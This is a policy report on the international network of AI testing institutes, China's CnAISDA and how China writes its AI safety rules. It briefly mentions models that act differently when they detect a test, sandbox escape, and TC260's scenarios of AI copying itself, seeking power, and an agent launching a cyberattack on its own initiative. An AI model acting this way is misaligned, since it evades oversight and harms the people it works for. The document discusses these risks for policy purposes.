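Government institutes can go further than expert meetings by running the same test on the same model and comparing results. The network of national institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a 2025 meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name, like those of the British and American institutes, does not include "safety".

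The network's first joint test, in November 2024, was a trial run. Members tested a model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and learned mostly about their own methods, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led another test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

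A third exercise, the largest of the three, tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, published in July 2025, reports the results. Singapore led one half, in which testers used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin, to see whether two models would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The models passed about 40 percent of the time in English. Even the best combinations of model and risk reached 60 to 70 percent, compared with about 99 percent in an earlier test of ordinary conversation. The earlier test used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough.

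The testers also used two other AI models to grade the agents' behaviour. The models' grades differed from those of human graders in about 23 percent of cases for one model and 28 percent for the other, and were too lenient in most languages. An institute that used only a model for grading to save money would therefore pass some agents that a person would fail.

In the other half, led by Britain, institutes ran two open-weight models on public hacking exercises and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text a model could use per attempt produced almost no extra successes. But the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated what the models could do, and a regulator who saw only the scores could wrongly conclude that a model was safe.

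In 2026 the network's members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good testing practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide includes advice on how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability. It is public, so a Chinese tester can follow it without joining the network.

### Why is China not a member?

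The founding statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) built on the Seoul Statement of Intent, which China had not signed. Kenya had not signed it either but still joined the network, so membership was not limited to its signatories. The public record does not show whether the founders excluded China, whether China ever asked to join, or whether any Chinese experts have taken part informally.

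China also had no obvious body to send, because the founding members were safety institutes and offices with a government mandate, and in November 2024 China had not yet chosen one. CnAISDA appeared three months later, when Chinese delegates already distrusted the network, according to Geopolitechs. Most likely nobody invited China at the start and China did not apply, but this is a guess.

There is little sign that China has participated informally. The published lists for the second and third joint tests include no Chinese institution, but they also omit the United States, which is a member. Companies and civil society groups attended the 2026 meeting in Seoul, and individual Chinese experts could have been among the attendees.

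### Which safety work can rivals share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that working on AI safety with a rival could make AI more capable in general, help the rival more than the country itself, expose secrets, or let the rival do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The researchers judge research on verification and shared protocols to be less risky than shared evaluations or shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster.

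The table applies their reasoning to four kinds of work that China and the United States might consider.

| Shared work | What it could reveal | Main danger | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test protocols | Little that both sides do not already know | One country writes its own interests into the rules | Agree on results to achieve, not on products to use |
| Verification methods | Details of chips and data-centre security | A hidden flaw that lets one side cheat | Publish the code and reward outsiders who find flaws |
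| Incident data | How a system failed and who is still vulnerable | The other side uses the weakness before anyone fixes it | Start with public incidents and common definitions |
| Dangerous-capability test sets | Which harmful skills experts look for | A rival trains a model to do well on them | Keep the questions secret and share the method |

Protocols are the easiest to share because they mostly record existing knowledge. The lesson about faulty test environments, for example, would help a Chinese institute test models better without making any Chinese model more dangerous. The political risk is greater than the technical one. Bucknall and colleagues note that Chinese organisations have pushed standards that favour them through a UN telecommunications body, although they regard such misuse as the exception.

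Verification means confirming a claim someone has made, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. In principle, an inspector can do this without learning anything else. Countries accepted unarmed foreign observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty because it limited the resolution of the cameras. But some proposed methods for verifying claims about AI depend on the chips themselves, and a country may have to reveal a good deal about its hardware to develop them with a rival. The United States is unlikely to want that while it tightens controls on chip exports to China. Methods that rely only on software look more realistic for now.

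At an October 2026 event, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing" of information about AI incidents, according to China Daily. The two countries would start with limited information, including cases that are already public, and share more over time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test, and on how to build sandboxes that models cannot escape. Both countries need to solve these problems and could discuss them without handing over a model.

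### Would shared tests teach a rival to build dangerous models?

Suppose American testers wrote 500 questions on the hardest steps in making a dangerous virus and gave them to a Chinese institute. A developer who obtained the questions could train a model until it answered them well. Weapons specialists could also learn which steps American experts consider difficult. The same risks would arise if a Chinese institute gave its questions to American testers.

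Testing techniques can have a similar effect. Testers try to draw out everything a model can do, and whatever works for them may also work for a developer. Telling a model to "think step by step" is a useful testing technique, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, but it also improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now include it in their models' standing instructions. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that even a conversation between experts can reveal abilities that a government wants to keep secret.

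Supporters of cooperation can answer that much useful testing has nothing to do with weapons. Rivals could compare how they test for false or biased content, or use public exercises, as the network did for hacking. Researchers have also built early versions of secure test environments that keep the test questions private. Supporters can also point to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate from October 2026, cited by China Daily, that the top Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmark scores. A developer that close to the frontier has less to learn from someone else's general testing techniques, though benchmark scores show little about how much weapons knowledge its models contain.

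These replies do not remove the objection to sharing the most dangerous questions. Even allies withhold some of them. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute, writing for the other members of the network, recommended that testers be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber datasets. The United States and China are therefore very unlikely to exchange theirs.

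Complete secrecy also carries risks. If a Chinese institute tests a model badly and the developer then publishes the weights, a terrorist anywhere can download it. The United States and China therefore each have an interest in the other's tests being good. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The devices were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons.

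A similar compromise may be possible for AI. Each country could write its own secret questions, run them on the same few open-weight models and exchange only the scores. If the two tests gave conflicting results on whether a model was dangerous, both countries would know that something was wrong with at least one test. A dishonest institute could still report false scores, and agreement about older models would not guarantee agreement about a new one. The arrangement would not require access to unreleased models, but each country would need an institute with permission to hold such questions and discuss the results abroad.

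## What is the China AI Safety and Development Association?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and state research institutes. Its stated job is to represent China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. It launched in Paris in February 2025 with the Chinese government's support, though officials have not explained what that support involves. Several members test AI models, but CnAISDA does not appear to run tests itself. As of October 2025, it had no staff or budget of its own.

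### Why China had no institute in 2024

China had plenty of candidates for a national AI safety institute but had not chosen one when the international network of institutes first met in November 2024. In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, written that week, Elmgren and Guest attributed the delay partly to competition over who would be in charge. Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local institute and hoped it would become the national one. Elmgren and Guest suspected similar manoeuvring within the party and the government over a national institute's location, staff and purpose.

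They named no ministries, and there is little direct evidence for this claim. It is plausible, though, because the CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology had all helped write China's AI rules, and whichever of them got the institute would have gained some influence over the others' work.

Prestige probably mattered too, since Britain and the United States had created the first institutes and China wants to lead in AI governance. Japan was less sensitive about this and named its institute by spelling out the English words "AI Safety Institute" in Japanese script. China also couldn't be sure that the network would admit it, and being turned away after founding an institute on a Western model would have been more embarrassing than not having one.

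It was also unclear how much the leadership cared about the risks such an institute would study. The fullest account of this period is Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews. According to the study, Chinese regulators first focused on keeping politically unwelcome material out of AI products, and from 2023 gave more weight to economic growth.

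In July 2024, the Communist Party's leaders gave their first strong signal on AI safety. At the Third Plenum, a meeting where they set out economic and social plans for the next five years, they called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" and placed it among major public safety issues such as pandemics. But the party's official explanation listed jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations as the things at risk, so it was unclear whether the leaders had dangerous frontier models in mind. Some observers still took the decision as a sign that a national AI safety institute was coming.

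### The institutes in Beijing and Shanghai

Shanghai and Beijing set up their own AI safety bodies without waiting for the central government. Shanghai created its AI Safety and Governance Laboratory on 8 July 2024, and Beijing created its Institute of AI Safety and Governance on 3 September, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. The Shanghai laboratory is a partnership between Shanghai AI Laboratory's governance research centre and a local centre that tests and certifies information security.

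The Beijing institute, or Beijing-AISI, answers to the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, according to Liu Chao Lab, a research group at Beijing Normal University. It draws research teams from universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and CAICT, and has partnerships with companies such as the AI security firm RealAI. Its remit includes the long-term risks of AI. Although it is a municipal body, it also wants to contribute to national strategy and "amplify" China's voice. It hosted a meeting with the British institute in October 2024.

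Its head is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Academy's Institute of Automation who has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. Zeng also directs a Beijing laboratory for "Safe AI and Superalignment", according to SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025). Superalignment means keeping AI systems that are more capable than people in line with human intentions. His deputy at the institute is Wei Kai of CAICT.

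Zeng also had national plans. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In a speech at the United Nations that September, he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. This network's name is a literal translation of the Chinese name under which CnAISDA launched five months later. DigiChina also found that an anonymous website had been using the same Chinese name since at least September 2024, so more than one group may have hoped to use it.

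Neither city's institute became a member of CnAISDA, but its website lists both Zeng and Wei among its leading figures, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, the parent of the Shanghai institute, is a member. The government thus included nearly everyone without promoting either city's institute over the other.

### How CnAISDA came about

Interest in a national institute first became public in June 2024 at a conference held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), where the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject and several Chinese panellists responded warmly. A month later, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang publicly argued that China should have one. Rumours of an imminent announcement continued through the autumn.

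Singer and colleagues give much of the credit for CnAISDA to a small group of well-connected people, most of them at Tsinghua University. Yao brought scientific standing and had been unusually blunt about the danger of AI. If people do nothing about it, he told a Shanghai audience in 2024, "we are going to be eliminated." Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, had chaired the expert body that wrote the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms, which require AI to remain under human control at all times. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, became the public face of CnAISDA, although its website did not list her.

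The eight founding members are:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- BAAI
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

Unlike the other members, CCID had done little on AI safety. Like CAICT, it is a research institute under MIIT. It coordinates more than twenty industry bodies, including the semiconductor association, and provides testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to handle administration, or to speak for economic development in a group dominated by safety specialists.

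The list also suggests that MIIT won the contest between ministries, since it has two institutes in CnAISDA while neither the CAC nor TC260 takes part. The CAC may have been shut out, or it may have had no interest in a body that meets foreigners. Either way, the CAC is the agency most likely to stop a dangerous model from reaching the Chinese public, and it has no visible part in the network that represents China on AI safety.

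CnAISDA introduced itself on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris summit. More than 60 experts attended, including some from Carnegie, Brookings and several Western universities. Xue, who chaired the meeting, called CnAISDA China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Tegmark said powerful AI systems should have to meet safety standards before deployment, as new drugs and nuclear plants do. But the event's theme was progress in AI and its applications, and one speaker from an MIIT laboratory talked about farming, business and healthcare.

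### Two names and two texts

CnAISDA's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English order. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home, where Xi Jinping regularly calls for a balance between the two. The Chinese name also uses "research network" instead of "association". The founders may have avoided "network" in English to prevent confusion with the international network of institutes. They do not seem to have been very strict about either choice, since Fu wrote "Network" in an English-language article and Tsinghua's notice about the Paris event used both word orders.

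A more interesting difference is in the document that CnAISDA shared at the launch, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages. In the English version, the members propose to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version proposes early warnings about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. This could be loose translation, but it may matter because thresholds were the main subject of the ministers' statement that China declined to sign in Seoul.

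Both versions give the United Nations the central role in consultations on governance and call for safety institutes to share good practice. Both also say the world should be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. Fu's article fits poorly with that last aim, because in it she defended open-source AI against Bengio's warnings. She argued that openness makes problems easier to find, even if it also makes misuse easier. To curb the spread of a dangerous open-weight model, someone would have to catch it before its release. The document does not say who would do this in China.

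### Who runs it and who pays for it?

In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), became the first official to confirm the government's support for CnAISDA. Concordia AI reported him as saying that several institutions had established it "with the support of the government". Singer and colleagues had guessed a month earlier that the NDRC might be the sponsor. Huo's remark makes that more likely, but he did not say which department gave the support.

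| | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | It is a network of existing institutions, with its address and telephone number at Tsinghua | Whether it exists as a legal entity |
| Government backing | An NDRC official confirmed it | Which department approved CnAISDA, and what it may say on China's behalf |
| Funding | It had no budget of its own in October 2025 | Who pays for its events |
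| Staff | It had no dedicated staff in October 2025; its website named ten experts at the launch | Who does the daily work |
| Decisions | It announced no director at the launch | How the members agree on a position, and whether officials must approve it |

The British institute, by comparison, began with about £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time staff. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a follow-up by the Carnegie researchers, reported that CnAISDA had no website in Chinese.

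The gap in the last row of the table may matter most to a foreign institute. If Xue or Yao told British testers that China would share a test method, the testers would not know whether this was a professor's opinion, the agreed view of eight institutions, or a decision the government had already cleared.

### Does it do the work of an institute?

CnAISDA does little research and evaluation, the first core function, under its own name. Its members include CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, which have all tested models for safety, so the network has expertise. But each member chooses its own tests and publishes its own results. If two of them disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, nobody at CnAISDA appears to be responsible for determining which was right and telling a minister. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) counts CnAISDA among the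 many Chinese bodies with a stake in AI safety, but concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

CnAISDA does not include TC260, China's main AI standards body. Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, published before CnAISDA existed, recommended five Chinese bodies as partners for foreign institutes. Four of them now belong to CnAISDA, if Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance is counted as part of the university. The fifth is TC260, the only one recommended specifically for standards. It has since created its own working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CnAISDA's members can advise on standards and test against them, but other bodies draft them.

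CnAISDA was created for international cooperation, the function in which it most resembles an AI safety institute. Foreign testers who want to talk to China no longer have to work out which of a dozen organisations to approach. However, these talks have not yet led to any publicly known joint testing. Some of the obstacles come from the United States, which in March 2025 put BAAI on its Entity List, restricting exports of American technology to it. The listing does not forbid discussion, but cautious lawyers would worry about a shared technical project. Singapore, which had already worked with BAAI on attacking models to find their weaknesses, would be an easier partner.

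Britain and the United States built their institutes as new government bodies, but Canada, France and India, like China, used networks of existing organisations. The network form alone therefore does not disqualify CnAISDA as a national AI safety institute. Unlike the British and American institutes, though, it has no visible domestic role.

### What has it done since Paris?

CnAISDA made its next major public appearance in July 2025, five months after its launch, when it ran a three-hour plenary at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plenary was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus on AI safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

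The plenary also released an updated version of the safety pledge that Chinese companies first signed in December 2024, adding a promise to take part in international dialogue on AI safety. The promise suited CnAISDA's purpose, but the pledge was CAICT's project. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was absent from the second round.

CnAISDA was much less visible at the next AI summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) contrasts China's muted presence there with CnAISDA's prominent launch in Paris. An I-AIIG researcher travelled with the official delegation and attended a side event on frontier AI safety, CnAISDA's subject, but I-AIIG's account of the trip does not mention CnAISDA.

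The network was still active in 2026. On 18 July, during that year's Shanghai conference, it organised a closed-door evening meeting on evaluation, standards and cooperation, with an emphasis on critical infrastructure. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that more than 70 people took part, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies.

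Yao opened the meeting with three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", by which he presumably meant that people lose abilities they hand over to AI. He also described his Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. Xue spoke about how to assess a country's AI capabilities. Xu Wei, also of Tsinghua, covered safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for AI safety. (Maturity models usually rate how well developed an organisation's practices are.)

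Participants discussed whether countries could recognise one another's standards and what role safety institutes should play. The published account lists no agreement, joint test or follow-up meeting. A closed meeting can still be useful without such results, since a British or Singaporean tester may have learned whom to call about a particular benchmark. The agenda was also much closer to a safety institute's work than the Paris agenda was, with talks on how to measure safety instead of on farming and healthcare.

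CnAISDA does not appear to have publicised any later activity by early December 2026, even though China and the United States opened a formal AI dialogue that autumn. The commerce ministry spoke for China on those talks, and Sun Xiaobo of the foreign ministry had answered press questions before the Shanghai conference, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). CnAISDA's members may have advised either ministry privately.

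### Did WAICO replace it?

In September 2025, when WAICO was still a proposal, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that WAICO would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Its reasoning was that WAICO would represent China and its allies abroad, including at the UN, while the CAC continued to regulate at home.

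WAICO, an intergovernmental organisation that Xi promoted in person, is now more politically important than CnAISDA, but it has not taken over CnAISDA's role. CnAISDA held its closed-door meeting two days after the signing of WAICO's founding agreement, and the Institute for AI International Governance wrote afterwards that CnAISDA would continue to represent China in exchanges with safety institutes worldwide.

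The two bodies also deal with different people. At least six of the ten members of the international network of institutes, including Britain, Japan and the United States, are outside WAICO, so it would be a poor place for China to discuss test methods with the British institute, for example. The prediction could still come true if WAICO began to write common evaluation standards and Western governments joined as observers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that those governments consider joining as observers.

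### A diplomatic front or the start of an institute?

Sceptics can make a good case that CnAISDA exists mainly to be seen by foreigners. It launched abroad, its website was in English, and its name puts safety before development only in English. One co-host of the July 2026 meeting, the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, belongs to the state's foreign-language publishing group, which presents China to the outside world. Even Singer and colleagues, who are fairly sympathetic, think the government backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted a part in global discussions.

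Yet "front" suggests that the people involved are insincere, which is hard to believe. Yao, Xue and Zeng have warned of catastrophic risks for years, and not only in English or to foreign audiences. If CnAISDA's purpose is to improve China's image on AI safety, Beijing should also be using it regularly, but China's diplomats went to New Delhi and negotiated with Washington without giving it any visible part.

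On a more hopeful reading, CnAISDA could grow. AI Frontiers calls it "potentially a kernel of important things to come", because its members already have experienced testers and its founders have access to senior officials. The British institute also grew out of a smaller taskforce, although that taskforce had its own money and staff.

Singer and colleagues also saw signs that the group might be influencing China's leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. But the expert who briefed the session was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of CnAISDA. The leaders had evidently heard concerns about AI from more than one source, so it's difficult to say how much CnAISDA's founders contributed.

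Singer and colleagues proposed using the July 2025 conference in Shanghai to judge how much influence CnAISDA had at home, based on how seriously top leaders treated frontier risks and whether concrete commitments followed. The results were mixed. Safety got its own plenary and an official endorsement, but Premier Li Qiang mostly repeated what he had said the year before, and the companies' new pledge did not define "frontier" risks.

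For now, CnAISDA works more like a standing committee than a front or a young institute. It gives foreigners a single point of contact and its members a reason to meet, but the tests, benchmarks and standards all belong to other organizations. To become an institute, it would need a budget and someone with the authority to tell CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory that its test was inadequate, and to report a dangerous model to the CAC even if a member had helped build it. The founders got eight institutions to join by not putting any of them in charge, which now makes it hard to give anyone that authority.

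## How does China write its AI safety rules and standards?

China usually turns policy goals into duties for companies in stages. Party and state leaders announce a goal, legislators pass broad laws, ministries write measures that companies must follow, and standards committees write the tests. This process has produced detailed rules on what public chatbots may say, but hardly any binding rules on the severe risks of frontier models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. TC260, a standards committee, covers those risks in non-binding guidance, and companies' own safety pledges are also voluntary.

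### The levels of Chinese rules

| Level | Who issues it | Example | Must a company obey it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decisions and state plans | Party leaders and the State Council | The 2017 national AI plan | No, but officials must act on it |
| Laws | The national legislature | Cybersecurity Law | Yes |
| Measures | One or more ministries | Interim Measures for generative AI, 2023 | Yes |
| Mandatory national standards (GB) | The market regulator and the standards administration | Labels for AI-generated content, 2025 | Yes |
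| Recommended national standards (GB/T) | The same two bodies | Basic requirements for generative AI services, 2025 | Not by itself |
| Technical documents | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework | No |

TC260 drafts standards but does not issue national ones. In May 2026, for example, the market regulator and the standards administration published 18 cybersecurity standards that TC260 had overseen, according to *网信产业动态周报*. Trade bodies also write group standards that may later become national ones, as Tang Ning of China's cybersecurity industry alliance described in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework focuses on").

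Since September 2025, ministry measures have required companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. An accompanying mandatory standard specifies how, including where visible labels go and what hidden information a file must contain.

A vice minister at MIIT said in August 2026 that China had nearly 200 key AI standards, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), a Xinhua report. The figure covers the whole sector and he gave no breakdown, so it doesn't show how many of the standards address safety.

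### How a chatbot gets approved

The rules for public chatbots took a little under eight years to pass through nearly every level in the table. In July 2017 the State Council set the goal that by 2025 China would have its first AI laws and ethical norms and be able to assess and control AI safety. The Cybersecurity Law had taken effect a month earlier. That law and two from 2021, on data security and personal information, gave the CAC a legal basis for regulating AI services, although legislators had not had chatbots in mind.

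The CAC published draft measures for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which is impossible for models trained on the internet. Later that month the Politburo called for attention both to developing general AI and to preventing its risks. In July the CAC and six other agencies, including the economic planners and MIIT, issued a softer final version that requires "effective measures" to improve the data. The economic planners and MIIT have an interest in growth, and their involvement probably helped soften the rules.

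The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers must use lawful training data. When they find illegal output, they must stop it, retrain the model and report it. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. In practice, these additional requirements cover almost any chatbot open to the Chinese public.

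The first approvals, including one for Baidu's Ernie Bot, came two weeks later, before TC260 had published even a draft of the test. TC260 released the draft in October 2023, a finished technical document in February 2024 and the national standard in April 2025. Approving several chatbots before writing down the requirements let regulators learn from real cases, but it must have been uncomfortable for the first applicants.

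Suppose that a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a chatbot. With the figures from TC260's 2024 document, the process looks roughly like this:

1. The company samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. It draws at least 1,000 questions from its test bank and checks the model's answers. At least 90 percent must be acceptable.
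3. It asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. It then asks 300 that the model should answer, including some on Chinese politics and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent.
4. It sends the CAC's provincial office an assessment report, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and the rules it gave to the people who labelled its data.
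5. The provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the CAC in Beijing.
6. If the CAC accepts the filing, the company gets a number, which it must display to users, and can launch.

The Chinese term for this, *bei'an* (备案), means putting something on record, but the process works like licensing. The CAC had recorded 302 such services by the end of 2024. A company that builds its product on a model already on the list usually only has to register with the local office.

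The test is only "recommended" under Chinese standards law. The ministry measures give it force because they require companies to submit an assessment, which reviewers expect to follow TC260's requirements. A company could legally use its own test, but it would probably wait a long time for its filing number.

### Why the chatbot test does not cover severe risks

None of the 31 risks in the national standard is about weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. TC260's 2024 document did advise providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it included no test or pass mark for these risks.

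Adding a few questions about viruses to the bank would not close the gap. The pass mark is 90 percent, so a chatbot can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still qualify. That may be tolerable for rude or politically awkward remarks, which each do limited damage, but not for weapons, where a single useful answer to the right person could be enough. A tester would also need to find out what the model can do with expert prompting and with its safeguards removed, but the filing test measures only how the finished product behaves.

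The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering a service to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train a very capable model and run it internally without filing anything. On a plain reading, a company that only publishes a model's weights is also exempt because it isn't offering a service that generates content, although the CAC could disagree.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

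TC260 deals with severe risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published every September since 2024, during the CAC's national cybersecurity week. None of the three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, told state television that regulators can still measure companies against version 3.0, and that companies that follow it may also win customers' trust, according to *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!").

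Wen writes that version 1.0 concentrated on risks inherent in the technology, such as biased data and models that nobody can explain, and on risks from its use, such as deepfakes. Version 2.0 gave more space to derivative risks, meaning the wider effects on jobs, ethics and society. Geopolitechs finds all three kinds of risk already in version 1.0 and describes the change as a move from a "declaration" to an "instruction manual", with more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life.

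TC260's framework has covered the risk of losing control of AI from the start. In 2024, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power, and so competed with humans for control. According to The Straits Times, the drafters added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario in 2025 and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

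On misuse, Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) calls version 2.0 perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that models absorb knowledge useful for weapons. The drafters worried that extremists could get this knowledge through systems that look up documents while answering. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) also credits TC260 with recognising both main routes to an AI catastrophe, though the paper is mostly about what a government should do once one begins.

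The proposed remedies in version 2.0 vary in quality:

- **Weapons.** Developers should keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training.
- **Loss of control.** People should keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.
- **Open-weight models.** Developers should do more to assess flaws that could spread from a base model to the products that others build on it.

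The advice on weapons data is concrete enough for a developer to follow. A one-click switch is also sensible, but it works only on computers the developer controls. Sheehan and Singer find the advice on open models unsatisfying, and their criticism seems fair, since the drafters themselves warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones.

### What changed in version 3.0

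TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") lists the CAC's data and technology support centre among the bodies that helped write it, so the CAC was probably familiar with the text before its release.

The biggest change is the attention to AI agents, which now have their own risk category and an appendix on managing them. TC260 lists stolen credentials, poisoned memories and agents that misunderstand what a user wants. It also describes an agent that has a legitimate task, decides by itself that a cyberattack would help, and carries one out. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has begun to speed up its own development by improving itself, and that people should watch whether the pace and direction of this development will escape human control. It calls for research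 into agreed rules for catastrophic risks, but in the same chapter it calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

The drafters want companies to test themselves, third parties to verify the results, and regulators to carry out spot checks. This would improve on a single test before launch, because models and their uses change afterwards. But Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's support centre, told CNR that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that state bodies had started to build a safety benchmark by July. The risks it addresses include data leaks and false answers.

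### Do the frameworks lead to binding rules?

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States has with comparable guidance from its own standards agency. They point out that TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0, and that the labelling standards followed within the year. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the number of people it reaches.

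Sheehan and Singer also argue that the framework is mainly for Chinese readers. They are probably right, because a document meant mostly for foreigners would be unlikely to come out at a domestic cybersecurity event and then lead to domestic standards. There is some evidence against their view, since TC260 supplied an English translation of version 1.0 and said that it wanted to promote consensus among governments and international organisations, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024).

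Their evidence is weaker for severe risks, where three versions of the framework have not yet led to a binding rule. Labels on AI-generated content are part of the CAC's traditional work of policing information, and the agency already had the powers and the motive to require them. A binding rule about weapons or loss of control would need tests that are still immature everywhere, and it might hold back companies that Beijing wants to succeed.

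Chinese opinion is also unsettled on how urgent such a rule would be. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. But in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with its own goals that threatened human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in an outlet this authoritative, but cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down.

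### What companies have promised

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which CAICT manages, published its safety commitments in December 2024. Signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Each promised to set up a team or structure for managing safety risks, test its models (including by red-teaming), protect its data and infrastructure, be more open about what its models can and can't do, and do research on frontier safety.

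The list covers much of what a careful developer would do. But unlike the companies that signed the Seoul commitments, its signatories did not promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk or to hold back a model they could not make safe, and the 2025 update did not add these promises. A company could therefore find that its new model was dangerous and release it without breaking any promise on the list.

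Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed thresholds in a risk management framework in July 2025, but nobody has to adopt them. The alliance cannot fine a member that breaks the pledge, and it does not seem to have publicly accused any member of doing so. The pledge may matter more as preparation for standards, because CAICT learns from it which practices companies will accept and could later propose those practices as standards.

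### What binds a frontier developer?

The table follows a Chinese developer whose new model turns out to be good at hacking and at biology.

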